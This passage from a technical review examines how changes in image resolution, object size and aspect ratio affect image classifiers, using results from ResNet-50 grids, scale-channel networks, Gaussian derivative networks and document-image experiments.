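Without the crop, larger test images still raise accuracy slightly, but the gain shrinks as training size grows. It is 1.6 points for the networks trained at 64 and 128 pixels, 0.6 for the one trained at 224 and 0.3 for the one trained at 384. This suggests that the gain comes from extra image detail, which should matter most when images are smallest.

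### Changes that a grid cannot separate

Reducing the test size from 384 to 128 pixels changes input size, object size and detail together, and cuts the number of positions in the final map from 144 to 16. Comparing networks along a row keeps the test images fixed, but the training images then differ in all these ways. An engineer can use the grid to predict accuracy at a given size, but not to determine whether a network misses a dog because the dog is too small or because its fur is no longer visible.

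Enlarging a small picture back to the training size before classifying it leaves lost detail as the main change. Liu, Zhu and Liu (2024), in *Multi-scale Unified Network for Image Classification*, compared this method with feeding small pictures in directly. They used eight older convolutional networks and shrank ImageNet's test pictures to 32 and 128 pixels. Results for five of the networks are:

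| Network | 32, direct | 32, enlarged to 224 | 128, direct | 128, enlarged to 224 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.5% | 19.6% | 64.7% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 3.6% | 25.4% | 67.6% | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| VGG16 | 3.9% | 14.4% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 74.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.6% | 16.2% | 58.7% | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 1.6% | 15.5% | 54.9% | 64.5% | 69.8% |

Enlarging the pictures first loses less accuracy in every case than giving them to the network directly. The difference at 32 pixels is between 10.5 and 21.7 points. At 128 pixels it is 3.1 points for VGG16 and 9.6 for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes in parallel, which is meant to help with objects of different scales, but it lost more accuracy than the other four networks when it received 128-pixel pictures directly.

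Liu and colleagues probably did not retrain the networks for the direct results, although the paper's caption mentions resizing the training images to the test size, which could mean that they did. Their ResNet-50 scored 64.7% at 128 pixels. This is close to the 65.4% that Touvron and colleagues measured for a network trained at 224 pixels and tested directly, and far from the 73.3% of a network trained at 128.

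Direct feeding measures the accuracy lost to everything that changes with image size, while enlarging mainly measures the loss from missing detail. The difference between them estimates how much accuracy is lost by using a smaller array when detail is equal. The large difference at 32 pixels isn't surprising, because ResNet-50's final feature map has shrunk to a single position at that size.

Combining the two studies puts three ways of handling a small picture in order:

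| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 64-pixel pictures | 128-pixel pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 224, fed directly (Touvron and colleagues) | 29.4% | 65.4% |
| Trained at 224, picture enlarged (Liu and colleagues) | 49.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained at the picture's size (Touvron and colleagues) | 63.2% | 73.3% |

The networks come from different training runs, and the one in the middle row is 1.8 points less accurate at 224 pixels, but the gaps at 64 pixels are much larger.

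### How much of the loss is missing information?

An enlarged 32-pixel picture lacks detail and also has a blur that is rare in sharp training pictures. An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps separate these two effects. They shrank training pictures to various sizes and enlarged them all back to 224 pixels, so that detail varied while the input size stayed fixed. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on 32-pixel pictures from 19.6% to 47.1%, but lowered its accuracy on full-detail pictures from 75.2% to 69.8%.

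Second, they built the Multi-scale Unified Network named in the title. Its first block has three versions, for pictures of about 32, 128 and 224 pixels, and all three share the remaining layers. The versions for smaller pictures use smaller filters and skip some of the halving steps, which preserves more spatial positions. During training, a penalty discourages the three versions from producing different features for the same picture. At test time, each picture goes to the version closest to its size. This network scored 61.8% on 32-pixel pictures and 75.1% on 224-pixel ones.

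A 32-pixel picture therefore contains enough information for at least 61.8% accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 loses 55.5 points on enlarged 32-pixel pictures. Missing information can account for at most about 13 of those points, and the rest come from how the network was built and trained.

The smaller losses are hard to interpret because accuracy rises sharply between 208 and 224 pixels of detail. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy barely changes from 176 pixels (71.6%) to 208 (71.8%), then reaches 75.2% at 224. The other three networks tested at all these sizes gain 2.8 to 3.9 points between 208 and 224. That step adds very little detail, so the gain probably comes from the extra resizing step or some other difference in preprocessing. If so, roughly half of the 6.3-point loss at 128 pixels has little to do with the pictures being small.

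### Which layers change most

To see where in a network the small pictures cause trouble, Liu and colleagues split several networks into five blocks and compared each block's output for 32-pixel and 224-pixel versions of the same pictures. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first calculates how similar every picture's features are to every other picture's. This gives one table of similarities for the small pictures, K₃₂, and one for the large pictures, K₂₂₄. The score is

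CKA = ⟨K₃₂, K₂₂₄⟩ / (‖K₃₂‖ ‖K₂₂₄‖),

where the top multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom divides out the overall size of each table. A score of 1 means that the block arranges the pictures in the same way at both sizes. Because CKA compares pictures with each other, it works even when the feature maps have different dimensions.

The early blocks scored lower than the middle ones, and the features of the final block also shifted markedly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the early layers are the most sensitive to image size and pass their errors on. This fits the retuning experiments on ResNet-50, in which much of the lost accuracy came back only when the whole network was retrained. It is also compatible with the finding of Yu and colleagues that the activations for two image sizes have nearly identical distributions in early layers and diverge in later ones, because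 the two studies measured different things. A layer can produce the same overall spread of values at both sizes and still respond differently to each individual image.

CKA shows where features differ, which isn't necessarily where accuracy is lost. Shrinking a picture is bound to change the output of early layers, because they respond to edges and fine texture, but later layers could in principle compensate. The network with three first blocks is better evidence that the early layers contribute to the loss. Changing mainly the first block raised accuracy on 32-pixel pictures to 61.8%, from 47.1% with varied-detail training alone. However, the new blocks, the reduced halving and the penalty all changed together, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

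Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025, *LR0.FM*) found the same pattern in a vision transformer that matches pictures with text. Its early layers differed more between small and full-size pictures than its deeper layers did. They then froze the network and added small trainable corrections to its tokens. Starting the corrections in the early blocks helped more than starting them later.

### Lost detail at a constant input size

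Wind farms need to identify distant birds, which may span only a few dozen pixels in a camera image. In *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (July 2026), Nishikawa tested how low resolution affects a classifier for six birds of prey by shrinking 1,882 central crops from 224 pixels to 128, 64 or 32 and enlarging them back to 224. The first test used EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and the second averaged the outputs of three small networks.

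| Detail kept | EfficientNet-B0 | Three networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| 128 pixels | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 64 pixels | 80.7% | 87.0% |
| 32 pixels | 63.6% | 63.4% |

Nishikawa limits the claim of fitness for use to birds that fill roughly 128 pixels or more, and calls the figures an "upper-side guide". Real long-range images also suffer from air turbulence, video compression, motion blur and badly placed crops, none of which the test includes. The figures may also be too high because the test pictures came from a split that can put frames of the same video in both training and test sets. In a separate check at full detail with a stricter split, EfficientNet-B0's recall (the share of each species' pictures it identifies, averaged over species) fell from 93.7% to 90.4%.

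A figure for accuracy at 32 pixels is hard to carry over from one project to another, even when the networks have similar accuracy at full detail. In a follow-up from September 2026, Nishikawa ran the same kind of test with the same architecture and the same number of training and test pictures. Accuracy at full detail was similar, at 91.9%, but at 32 pixels it was 48.5%, about 15 points lower than in July. The spread between training runs at low detail was only 1.5 to 4.3 points, much less than that gap. The July network had learned partly from a larger network's outputs, but repeating that in September made no difference at 32 pixels. The training schedules differed, and the resizing filters may have differed too.

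Pathak and colleagues ran a broader version of this test, with 66 vision-language models and 15 collections of pictures. These models classify a picture by choosing the text label that best matches it, without training on the specific categories. One of them, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, averaged 69.6% accuracy at 224 pixels, 68.8% at 128, 65.2% at 64, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Larger models tended to retain more of their accuracy. Models with a 336-pixel input retained less than their 224-pixel counterparts, probably because a 16-pixel picture must be enlarged more to fill the larger input. Enlarging pictures with software that invents plausible detail lowered accuracy further. In one comparison, the same model scored 25.0% on plainly enlarged 16-pixel pictures and between 8.8% and 20.9% with five such programs.

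Their benchmark also corrects retention for guessing. One model scored 2.7% on a set of 100 aircraft types and 1% after the pictures were reduced to 16 pixels. That is a retention of 37%, among the highest in the comparison, for a model that was guessing. The benchmark therefore multiplies retention by

1 − exp(−200 × E²),

where E is the full-detail accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, both as fractions. For the aircraft model, E is 0.017 and the corrected score is about 2%. For a model 30 points above chance, the factor is practically 1.

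### Grids for newer models

Recent work includes fewer complete grids of classifier accuracy by training and test size. For ResNet-50, *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* comes closest to one. It reports training at four small sizes, and also training on 224-pixel crops while shrinking the feature maps after the first convolution. With similar training compute, the second method gave better accuracy than training on smaller images. The first layer still receives full detail, which fits the evidence that small images harm early layers most.

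*ILIAS* (2025), a benchmark for finding photographs of one particular object in a huge collection, tested twelve image encoders at 224, 384, 512 and 724 pixels. All twelve did best above their training size. Two versions of the same base model, SigLIP, make a small grid. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches appear nearer the top of the results:

| SigLIP base model | Tested at 224 | Tested at 384 | Tested at 512 | Tested at 724 |
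|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 224 | 9.1 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Trained at 512 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 20.2 |

Here too, reducing the image size does far more harm than increasing it. But finding one particular object depends on fine detail much more than naming its category does, so these results are a poor guide to how many points of accuracy a classifier would lose.

In *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*, medical question-answering models performed 7.0% to 48.7% worse, depending on the task, when tested on images below their training resolution.

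For large vision transformers, the best way to handle a small picture may differ from the order found for ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage points that Nishikawa gained by retraining at the small size instead of enlarging the bird pictures for a 224-pixel network, averaged over 30 training runs:

| Network | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +47.8 | +33.2 | +19.6 | +3.4 |
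| EfficientNet-B0 | +37.2 | +27.1 | +15.2 | +1.4 |
| DINOv2-L | +11.3 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| DINOv3-L | +7.0 | −10.7 | −5.8 | −0.9 |

DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L are large transformers that learned general features from unlabelled pictures before Nishikawa trained them on birds. In all 30 runs at 32 and 48 pixels, retraining helped the convolutional networks and hurt these two transformers. Nishikawa suggests that training on tiny inputs may damage the features the transformers started with, but did not test this. Another possible cause is the number of tokens, since a 32-pixel picture gives DINOv3-L only 4, while the same picture enlarged to 224 pixels gives it 196.

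## Experiments that vary only the size of the object

*Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021) separates object size from input size by keeping the input size fixed and rescaling the object inside it. This directly tests whether a network trained on some object sizes can recognize objects of other sizes.

### Digits in a fixed array

Jansson and Lindeberg used pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each centred on a black 28×28 background. They rescaled the pictures by factors between 1/2 and 8 and placed them in the middle of a black 112×112 array. At a factor of 1 the picture is 28 pixels wide, at 4 it fills the array, and at 8 only its central quarter fits. Because the digits have a black margin, they typically stay whole up to a factor of about 5.7 (4√2).

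The standard network had eight convolutional layers and about 90,000 weights, with enough depth for its receptive field to cover large digits. Jansson and Lindeberg trained separate copies on 50,000 digits of size 1, size 2 or size 4, without random crops or other size changes. Another copy trained on the same number of digits with sizes drawn from the range 1 to 4, spread so that sizes from 1 to 2 were as common as sizes from 2 to 4. They tested every copy on 10,000 digits at each of 17 sizes and averaged three runs with different random seeds. Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, an earlier version of the work, list the accuracy at each size. Nine of the 17 are below:

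| Test size | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 4 | Trained at 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 61.84% | 14.37% | 9.89% | 67.34% |
| 1/√2 | 96.10% | 22.17% | 11.33% | 93.71% |
| 1 | 99.32% | 53.57% | 13.57% | 98.70% |
| √2 | 85.36% | 95.52% | 18.54% | 99.23% |
| 2 | 36.82% | 99.38% | 44.93% | 99.34% |
| 2√2 | 22.38% | 90.31% | 95.19% | 99.31% |
| 4 | 14.47% | 40.85% | 99.40% | 98.45% |
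| 4√2 | 11.50% | 23.69% | 92.99% | 81.25% |
| 8 | 10.68% | 16.68% | 47.63% | 38.17% |

The single-size networks keep most of their accuracy when digit size changes by a factor of about √2, but not when it changes much more. Accuracy falls by 3 to 4 points when digits are smaller than in training by that factor, and by 6 to 14 points when they are larger. It is between 37% and 62% at a factor of two, and between 10% and 17% at a factor of four or more, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits.

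The networks trained at sizes 1 and 2 lose more accuracy on digits twice their training size than on digits half that size. ResNet-50 networks trained without random resized crop also performed worse under enlargement than under reduction. But the digit network trained at size 4 is slightly more accurate at double size than at half size.

### Training on a range of sizes

Training on sizes 1 to 4 gives an average accuracy of 99.09% across that range, compared with 61.67% for single-size training. The 61.67% is an average over three single-size networks, the best of which was trained at size 2, in the middle of the range, and reaches 79.88%. At the ends of the range, the varied-size network is slightly less accurate than a network trained only at that size. At size 4, for example, its error rate is 1.55%, compared with 0.60% for the single-size network.

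Outside the range, training on varied sizes brings no overall benefit:

| Trained at | Tested at 1/2 to 1 | Tested at 1 to 4 | Tested at 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.26% | 50.78% | 11.85% |
| 2 | 27.87% | 79.88% | 26.08% |
| 4 | 11.45% | 54.35% | 82.59% |
| 1 to 4 | 88.23% | 99.09% | 73.98% |

Below the lower edge, the varied-size network does about as well on average as the one trained only at size 1. It is better at size 1/2 and slightly worse at the sizes between 1/2 and 1. Above the upper edge, it averages 8.6 points worse than the network trained only at size 4. These averages include the edge sizes, which are in the training range. Without size 4, the varied-size network averages 67.9% above the upper edge and the network trained only at size 4 averages 78.4%, a gap of 10.5 points.

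Digits are partly cut off at the largest sizes, but both networks classify the same cropped digits, so cropping alone doesn't explain the gap. The varied-size network is also less accurate at size 4.8, where digits are still whole (95.40% versus 98.71%). This may be because it trained on fewer large digits: only about an eighth of its training digits, or 6,250, were within a factor of 1.19 of size 4, while the single-size network had 50,000 at exactly that size. But the varied-size network had just as few digits near size 1, and its accuracy below the lower edge wasn't worse on average, so this can't be the whole explanation.

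Training on a range of sizes moves the point at which accuracy collapses, but accuracy then falls about as steeply. The varied-size network scores 81.25% on digits √2 times as large as its largest training digits, and 38.17% on digits twice as large. The network trained only at size 1 scores 85.36% and 36.82% at the same multiples of its training size. Jansson and Lindeberg also trained networks on the narrower ranges 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, and again found no improvement outside the training range.

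### Why matching two sizes leaves a third undetermined

A standard network can learn to treat a digit of size 1 and a digit of size 2 as the same thing without learning anything general about enlargement.

Suppose a stroke of a "7" is 3 pixels wide at size 1, 6 at size 2 and 12 at size 4. Training on sizes 1 and 2 can produce one set of filters that responds to 3-pixel strokes and another that responds to 6-pixel strokes, with later layers in which either response raises the score for a "7". This network classifies every training picture correctly. Its response to a 12-pixel stroke has no effect on the training error, so training doesn't correct that response if it is wrong.

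A standard convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, but nothing links its filters for 3-pixel strokes to those for 12-pixel strokes, so it has to learn each size from examples.

Sizes inside the training range are easier because the training digits always include a similar size. Networks trained on a single size tolerate small changes, so closely spaced training sizes can cover the gaps between them. Outside the range, the difference from the nearest training size grows steadily. Perzanowski and Lindeberg, whose later experiments appear below, connect the poor accuracy outside the range to theoretical work by Domingos and by Courtois and colleagues, which describes ordinary deep networks as interpolating between their training examples and extrapolating poorly.

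### Scale-channel networks

A network can also have a link between sizes built into its design. Jansson and Lindeberg did this with *scale-channel networks*, which process several rescaled copies of a picture at once:

1. The network makes copies of the input picture, enlarged or shrunk by a series of fixed factors. In the main experiments there were 17 copies, each differing from the next by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19.
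2. It crops or pads every copy around the centre to the same array size. An enlarged copy therefore shows only the middle of the picture, while a shrunken copy shows a wider area with less detail. The researchers call this *foveated* processing, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision.
3. The same small convolutional network, with the same weights, processes each copy and gives ten class scores. Each copy and its pass through the network form a *scale channel*.
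4. For each class, the network takes either the maximum or the average of the scores from all the channels. This is the pooling step.

Suppose all the training digits have size 1 and a test digit has size 4. The channel that shrinks the picture by a factor of four then receives almost the same array that the unscaled channel received in training. Because both channels use the same weights, its scores are also almost the same.

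The general argument is short. Let φ be the small network and f_s the picture f rescaled by a factor s. With maximum pooling, the final scores are

F(f) = max over s of φ(f_s).

When the picture is enlarged by a factor t, the channel with factor s receives f_t rescaled by s, which is f_st. The channel with factor st received this same input before the enlargement. The outputs therefore move along the row of channels without changing. If the row were infinitely long and t matched its spacing, it would contain the same outputs as before, so their maximum would be unchanged.

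Features that shift in this predictable way are *scale-equivariant* (Jansson and Lindeberg say "covariant"), and a final output that stays the same is *scale-invariant*. Real networks only approximate these properties because they have a finite number of channels and work with pixels.

### Pooling and concatenation

The pooling step is essential. Jansson and Lindeberg compared it with concatenation, which places the scores from all the channels side by side and lets another trained layer combine them. They also tested a sliding-window network, which applies the small network at many positions across each rescaled copy and takes the maximum over positions and channels. The results for single-size training average the networks trained at sizes 1, 2 and 4:

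| Network | Single-size training, tested at 1 to 4 | Trained at 1 to 4, tested at 1 to 4 | Trained at 1 to 4, tested at 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.67% | 99.09% | 73.98% |
| Channels concatenated | 59.00% | 99.33% | 89.54% |
| Sliding window | 97.60% | 98.82% | 79.40% |
| Maximum over channels | 99.32% | 99.32% | 94.37% |
| Average over channels | 99.32% | 99.40% | 96.50% |

Pooled networks trained on a single size reach about 99.3% accuracy over the whole size range from 1 to 4. The choice of training size changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and adding varied sizes to the training data hardly helps. The pooled networks have about 70,000 weights, fewer than the standard network.

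Concatenation with single-size training does no better than a standard network, although its channels also share weights. The layer that combines the channels has separate weights for each one. If every training digit has size 2, the channels that would matter for much larger or smaller digits carry little useful information, and their weights in the combining layer can take almost any value without raising the training error. A digit of a new size produces its clearest signal in a channel where these weights are arbitrary. Adding channels can make this worse. After training at size 2, a concatenating network with three channels had 39.84% accuracy at size 4, while one with five channels had 17.48%. At size 1/2, the five-channel network had 1.84% accuracy, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

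The combining layer could in principle learn equal weights for all the channels, which would amount to average pooling, but training at one size does not favor equal weights. Training on varied sizes provides examples at other sizes, and the concatenating network then reaches 99.33% accuracy on sizes within the training range.

The sliding-window network fails in a more limited way. Its enlarged copies contain many views of parts of a digit, and a strong response to one part can outweigh the correct response to the whole. For example, the loop of an enlarged "9" could look like a "0". This fits the network's steep losses in accuracy on large digits. The foveated networks avoid most of the problem by processing one centred view per channel.

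Jansson and Lindeberg's records of which channels contributed most to each decision also support this account. The dominant scale rose in proportion to the size of the test digit in the pooled networks, but stayed closer to the training size in the concatenating network.

Missing detail explains little of the standard network's 37.5-point loss on digits shrunk to size 1/2. The network with maximum pooling, trained at size 1, still classifies 98.71% of these digits correctly, so they contain nearly all the information needed to classify them.

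### Limits of scale channels

A scale-channel network covers only the sizes that its channels span. Jansson and Lindeberg trained pooled networks on digits of size 2, with channels covering four ranges. The narrowest range was √2 to 2√2, and the widest was 1/2 to 8. Networks with a wider span of channels had high accuracy over a wider range of test sizes, even though the training digits were the same.

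Accuracy also depends on the spacing between channels. With channels a factor of two apart, a network with maximum pooling scored 99.20% on digits of size 2 but 97.58% at size √2, which falls halfway between two channels. Reducing the spacing to √2 raised accuracy at that size to 99.32%, and reducing it further to 2^(1/4) made almost no difference. Each extra channel requires another pass through the network, so there is little reason to space them more closely than √2 on this task.

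The shifting argument requires an infinite number of channels. In a finite row, the strongest response can move off the end, and a response to an irrelevant structure can move in. Jansson and Lindeberg recommend adding a few channels beyond the sizes that matter and training the whole network from scratch, so that it learns to give low scores to copies that are much too large or too small.

With average pooling, training at size 1 gives 98.94% accuracy at size 4 but 71.31% at size 8, where much of the digit lies outside the picture. No arrangement of channels can restore that missing information. It accounts for only some of the loss, however, since training at size 4 raises accuracy at size 8 to 88.68%. The design also assumes that the object is centred, because it rescales every copy around the middle of the picture.

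### Small photographs

Jansson and Lindeberg repeated the test with the photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained a seven-layer network on the original pictures and tested it on pictures rescaled by factors between 1/2 and 2, always in a 32×32 array:

| Network | Half size | Double size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 40% | about 30% |
| Scale channels with maximum or average pooling | above 70% | about 50% |

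The pooled networks keep a large advantage but lose much of the near-perfect invariance they had on digits. The test is harder partly because it changes more than object size. Halving a picture removes detail that was already scarce at 32 pixels, and mirrored copies of the picture's edges fill the rest of the array. At double size, only the central quarter of the photograph fits. Since CIFAR-10 objects nearly fill their pictures, this cuts off parts of the object as well as the background.

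Concatenation helped on CIFAR-10, unlike on the digits, but less than pooling did. CIFAR-10 photographs already contain objects of somewhat different sizes, so the combining layer had some examples to learn useful weights from. The standard network, trained on the same photographs, still lost accuracy at sizes only slightly different from the original.

### Rescaling the filters instead of the picture

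Shrinking a picture by a factor of two has nearly the same effect as doubling the width of the filters. In *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Lindeberg (2020) used this equivalence in a network with rescaled filters and tested the network on the same digits.

Each filter blurs the picture with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve of width σ, and measures how quickly the blurred brightness L changes across it. One layer's response to a single input map is

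C₀ + C₁L_x + C₂L_y + ½(C₃L_xx + 2C₄L_xy + C₅L_yy).

Here L_x and L_y measure the slope of the brightness in the two directions, and the terms with two-letter subscripts measure its curvature. Training sets the weights C₀ to C₅, while σ normally stays fixed. The filter multiplies each slope by σ and each curvature by σ². When a picture is doubled in width and height, its brightness changes half as quickly from one pixel to the next. Doubling σ compensates exactly, so the wider filter gives the same response to the enlarged picture. As before, the network runs several channels with shared weights, each with a different starting σ, and pools their scores.

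In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) trained Gaussian derivative networks at size 1 only and tested them at sizes from 1/2 to 2. Their first dataset was Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey pictures of clothing on black backgrounds. Even the doubled pictures fit completely in the 72×72 array, so this is a cleaner test of enlargement than the largest MNIST digits. Accuracy was about 93% at size 1 and almost the same at size 2. At half size it fell by 4 to 7 points, which the researchers attribute to lost information and sampling effects. A network with only one channel lost accuracy rapidly as the pictures grew or shrank.

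On CIFAR-10, the networks with several channels scored 85% to 86% at size 1. They lost 8 to 10 points at half size and 7 to 9 at double size. Their accuracy at double size was far higher than the roughly 50% that Jansson and Lindeberg measured, but the array was 64×64, so the whole doubled photograph fitted inside it. Perzanowski and Lindeberg therefore don't treat the two results as comparable. The difference suggests that much of the earlier loss came from cropping, although the networks also differ.

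Perzanowski and Lindeberg also tested whether training on a narrow range of object sizes carries over to other sizes, using traffic signs in 16 categories and aerial photographs in nine. The objects were 17 to 64 pixels wide and lay at random positions in a 64×64 array. The researchers trained separate networks on small (17 to 32 pixels), medium (33 to 48) and large (49 to 64) objects, and tested each network on the full range. To handle the random positions, they took the maximum response over the whole array instead of reading the scores at its centre. They report better accuracy at unfamiliar sizes than three other scale-equivariant designs achieved, but the figures for those designs came from an earlier study rather than new runs. The training sets were small, at 400 traffic signs and 225 aerial objects.

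*Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) extends the design to deeper networks by adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and make deep networks easier to train. The paper reports substantially higher accuracy, closer to that of modern ResNets, and good results at unfamiliar sizes. The tests included a new rescaled version of STL-10, another ten-category collection of photographs, again with one training size and test sizes spanning a factor of four. Of three ways to pool the channels, log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum, was the most reliable.

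### From digits to natural images

The √2 limit applies only to networks whose training pictures hardly vary in object size. In natural photographs, objects appear at different sizes because some are near and others distant, and random resized crop adds more variation. The ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, for example, lost only 0.4 points when the test images and the objects in them doubled in size. The losses on digits therefore don't predict how much such a network will lose.

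The extrapolation result probably applies beyond digits, because its explanation doesn't depend on them. The ImageNet grids are consistent with this: networks trained with random resized crop lost little accuracy on enlarged objects within the crop's range of magnifications and far more on objects well outside it. Those tests changed the input size along with the object size, so they can't confirm the explanation on their own.

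The evidence for scale-equivariant networks on natural images is narrower, because the photographic tests have at most 16 categories and cover a fourfold range of sizes. In natural scenes, sizes can vary by a factor of 100 or more. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that one kind of processing could give full invariance over that range, because distant and close objects differ so much in visible detail. They suggest using scale channels as one part of a larger system.

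Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) argue that a vision system shouldn't need to see a new object from every distance at which it must later recognise it. They also question how well training on artificially rescaled pictures works over wide size ranges. On the digits, this training worked very well for the sizes it covered. The standard network trained on sizes 1 to 4 came within about 0.3 points of the best scale-channel network in that range, so the case for built-in invariance is stronger when the test sizes are unpredictable. It is also stronger when training pictures are scarce. When Jansson and Lindeberg used fewer training digits but kept the full range of sizes from 1 to 4, the pooled networks held up best.

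## Aspect ratio, stretching and padding

Engineers can fit a wide image into a square input by distorting its shape, padding it with blank space or cropping its sides, but each method loses something. The best choice depends heavily on how they prepared the training images, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of distortion from the effect of preparing the training and test images differently.

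### A widescreen picture in a square array

Take a video frame of 1920×1080 pixels, which has an aspect ratio of 1.78, and suppose that a dog in the middle of it spans 300×300 pixels. A network trained at 224×224 could receive the frame in any of these forms:

| Method | Array | Dog spans | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 224×224 | 35×62 | Objects are 1.78 times too narrow for their height |
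| Padding to fit | 224×224 | 35×35 | 44% of the array is blank |
| Central crop at full height | 224×224 | 62×62 | 44% of the width |
| Standard test recipe | 224×224 | 71×71 | 51% of the width and 12.5% of the height |
| Non-square array | 384×224 | 60×62 | Almost none, but the array has an unfamiliar shape |

Both losses are 44% because each equals 1 − 1080/1920. Padding leaves 49 blank rows above the picture and 49 below it, while the full-height crop removes 420 pixels from each side of the frame. The standard recipe removes more because it also trims the top and bottom. It keeps only the central 945×945 pixels, or 43% of the frame, so a dog near the left edge would be cut out.

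Padding preserves the dog's shape but leaves it half as wide as under the standard recipe (35 pixels instead of 71), and classifiers are less accurate on unusually small objects. The blank bands are also unfamiliar to a network trained on unpadded images. In a ResNet-50, three of the seven rows in the final feature map are centred on blank pixels, and these rows contribute 43% of the global average.

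Stretching keeps the whole scene and fills the array. The stretched dog covers 1.78 times as many pixels as the padded one, so it retains more vertical detail.

A convolutional network with global average pooling can also take a non-square image. At 384×224 pixels, the remaining distortion is under 4% and the final feature map has 12×7 positions, but computation takes about 71% longer than at 224×224. Some vision transformers train on images in their native aspect ratios, which a later section covers.

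### How much stretching ordinary training includes

The default random resized crop uses aspect ratios from 3/4 to 4/3, so it already makes some objects up to 1.33 times too narrow or too flat. *Adaptive Fractional Dilated Convolution Network for Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2020) gives the same range for the usual ImageNet recipe and notes that this cropping trains networks to be insensitive to distortion.

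A 4:3 photograph squeezed into a square array lies at the edge of the training range. The widescreen ratio, 16/9, is the square of 4/3, so squeezing a whole widescreen frame into a square array has the same effect as applying the strongest squeeze in training twice. An upright phone video, with a ratio of 9/16, is equally distorted in the other direction.

This range covers only the distortion that preprocessing adds. Training photographs also contain natural variation in proportions. For example, dogs look narrower from the front than from the side. A stretch of 1.78 therefore need not make accuracy fall sharply. But natural variation is a poor substitute for stretching, because stretching also turns wheels into ovals and changes the angle of every slanted line.

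### Evidence from ImageNet networks

An early large test changed the proportions of objects together with their position and size. Karianakis, Dong and Soatto (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location*, asked how well AlexNet and VGG16 cope with such variation. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and compared their errors on whole pictures with their errors on boxes that people had drawn around the main object. The table gives top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring ones:

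| Input | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.96% | 13.24% |
| Object's box | 20.41% | 12.44% |
| Box plus a 10-pixel margin | 17.65% | 10.30% |
| Average over eight boxes, with margins of 0 to 70 pixels | 14.22% | 7.84% |

Knowing where the object was helped little unless the box included some background. Averaging predictions over several boxes helped much more. The researchers then replaced the hand-drawn boxes with boxes from an algorithm that proposes likely objects, and combined these with ordinary crops. Averaging 32 such views gave errors of 15.82% for AlexNet and 8.02% for VGG16, compared with 17.55% and 8.85% for 150 ordinary crops. They concluded that the networks handled variation in position, size and proportions less well than this simple averaging, but cautioned that they had tested only two architectures.

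Karianakis and colleagues stretched every proposed box to fit the network's square input, but kept the proportions of the ordinary crops. Adding the stretched views lowered the error, so they were still useful despite the distortion. The experiment doesn't show how much the distortion reduced accuracy, because the boxes also enlarged the object and removed background.

*Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) compared stretched and undistorted images more directly. It introduced a way for networks with fixed output layers to accept images of any height and width. The comparison used Caltech101, which has 9,144 images in 102 categories, with 30 training images per category and ten random splits. Accuracy was 89.91% with images stretched to 224×224 and 91.44% with full, undistorted images. The undistorted images had a shorter side of 224 pixels,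 so they contained more pixels than the stretched ones, which may explain part of the 1.5-point difference.

Neither study measures accuracy at a series of stretch factors with everything else fixed. A clean test would run a standard ImageNet classifier on square pictures narrowed by factors from 1 to 2, while keeping the area of each object constant. It could show whether accuracy drops soon after 1.33, where the training range ends, or declines slowly.

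### Training and testing with the same preparation

Experiments in which researchers prepared the training and test images the same way don't support a general rule that preserving an object's shape improves accuracy.

Tensmeyer and Martinez (2017), in *Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification*, trained networks based on AlexNet from scratch on two large collections. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned office documents in 16 categories, such as letters and forms. ANDOC contains 880,000 genealogical records from 974 sources, and its pages vary more in shape. Each figure is the average of two networks:

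| Collection and input size | Stretched | Padded | Three crops averaged | Original shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP, 227 pixels | 89.25% | 89.02% | 88.68% | 88.51% |
| RVL-CDIP, 384 pixels | 90.84% | 90.89% | 89.94% | 88.71% |
| ANDOC, 227 pixels | 96.73% | 96.59% | 96.57% | 96.20% |
| ANDOC, 384 pixels | 97.14% | 97.03% | 97.05% | 97.15% |

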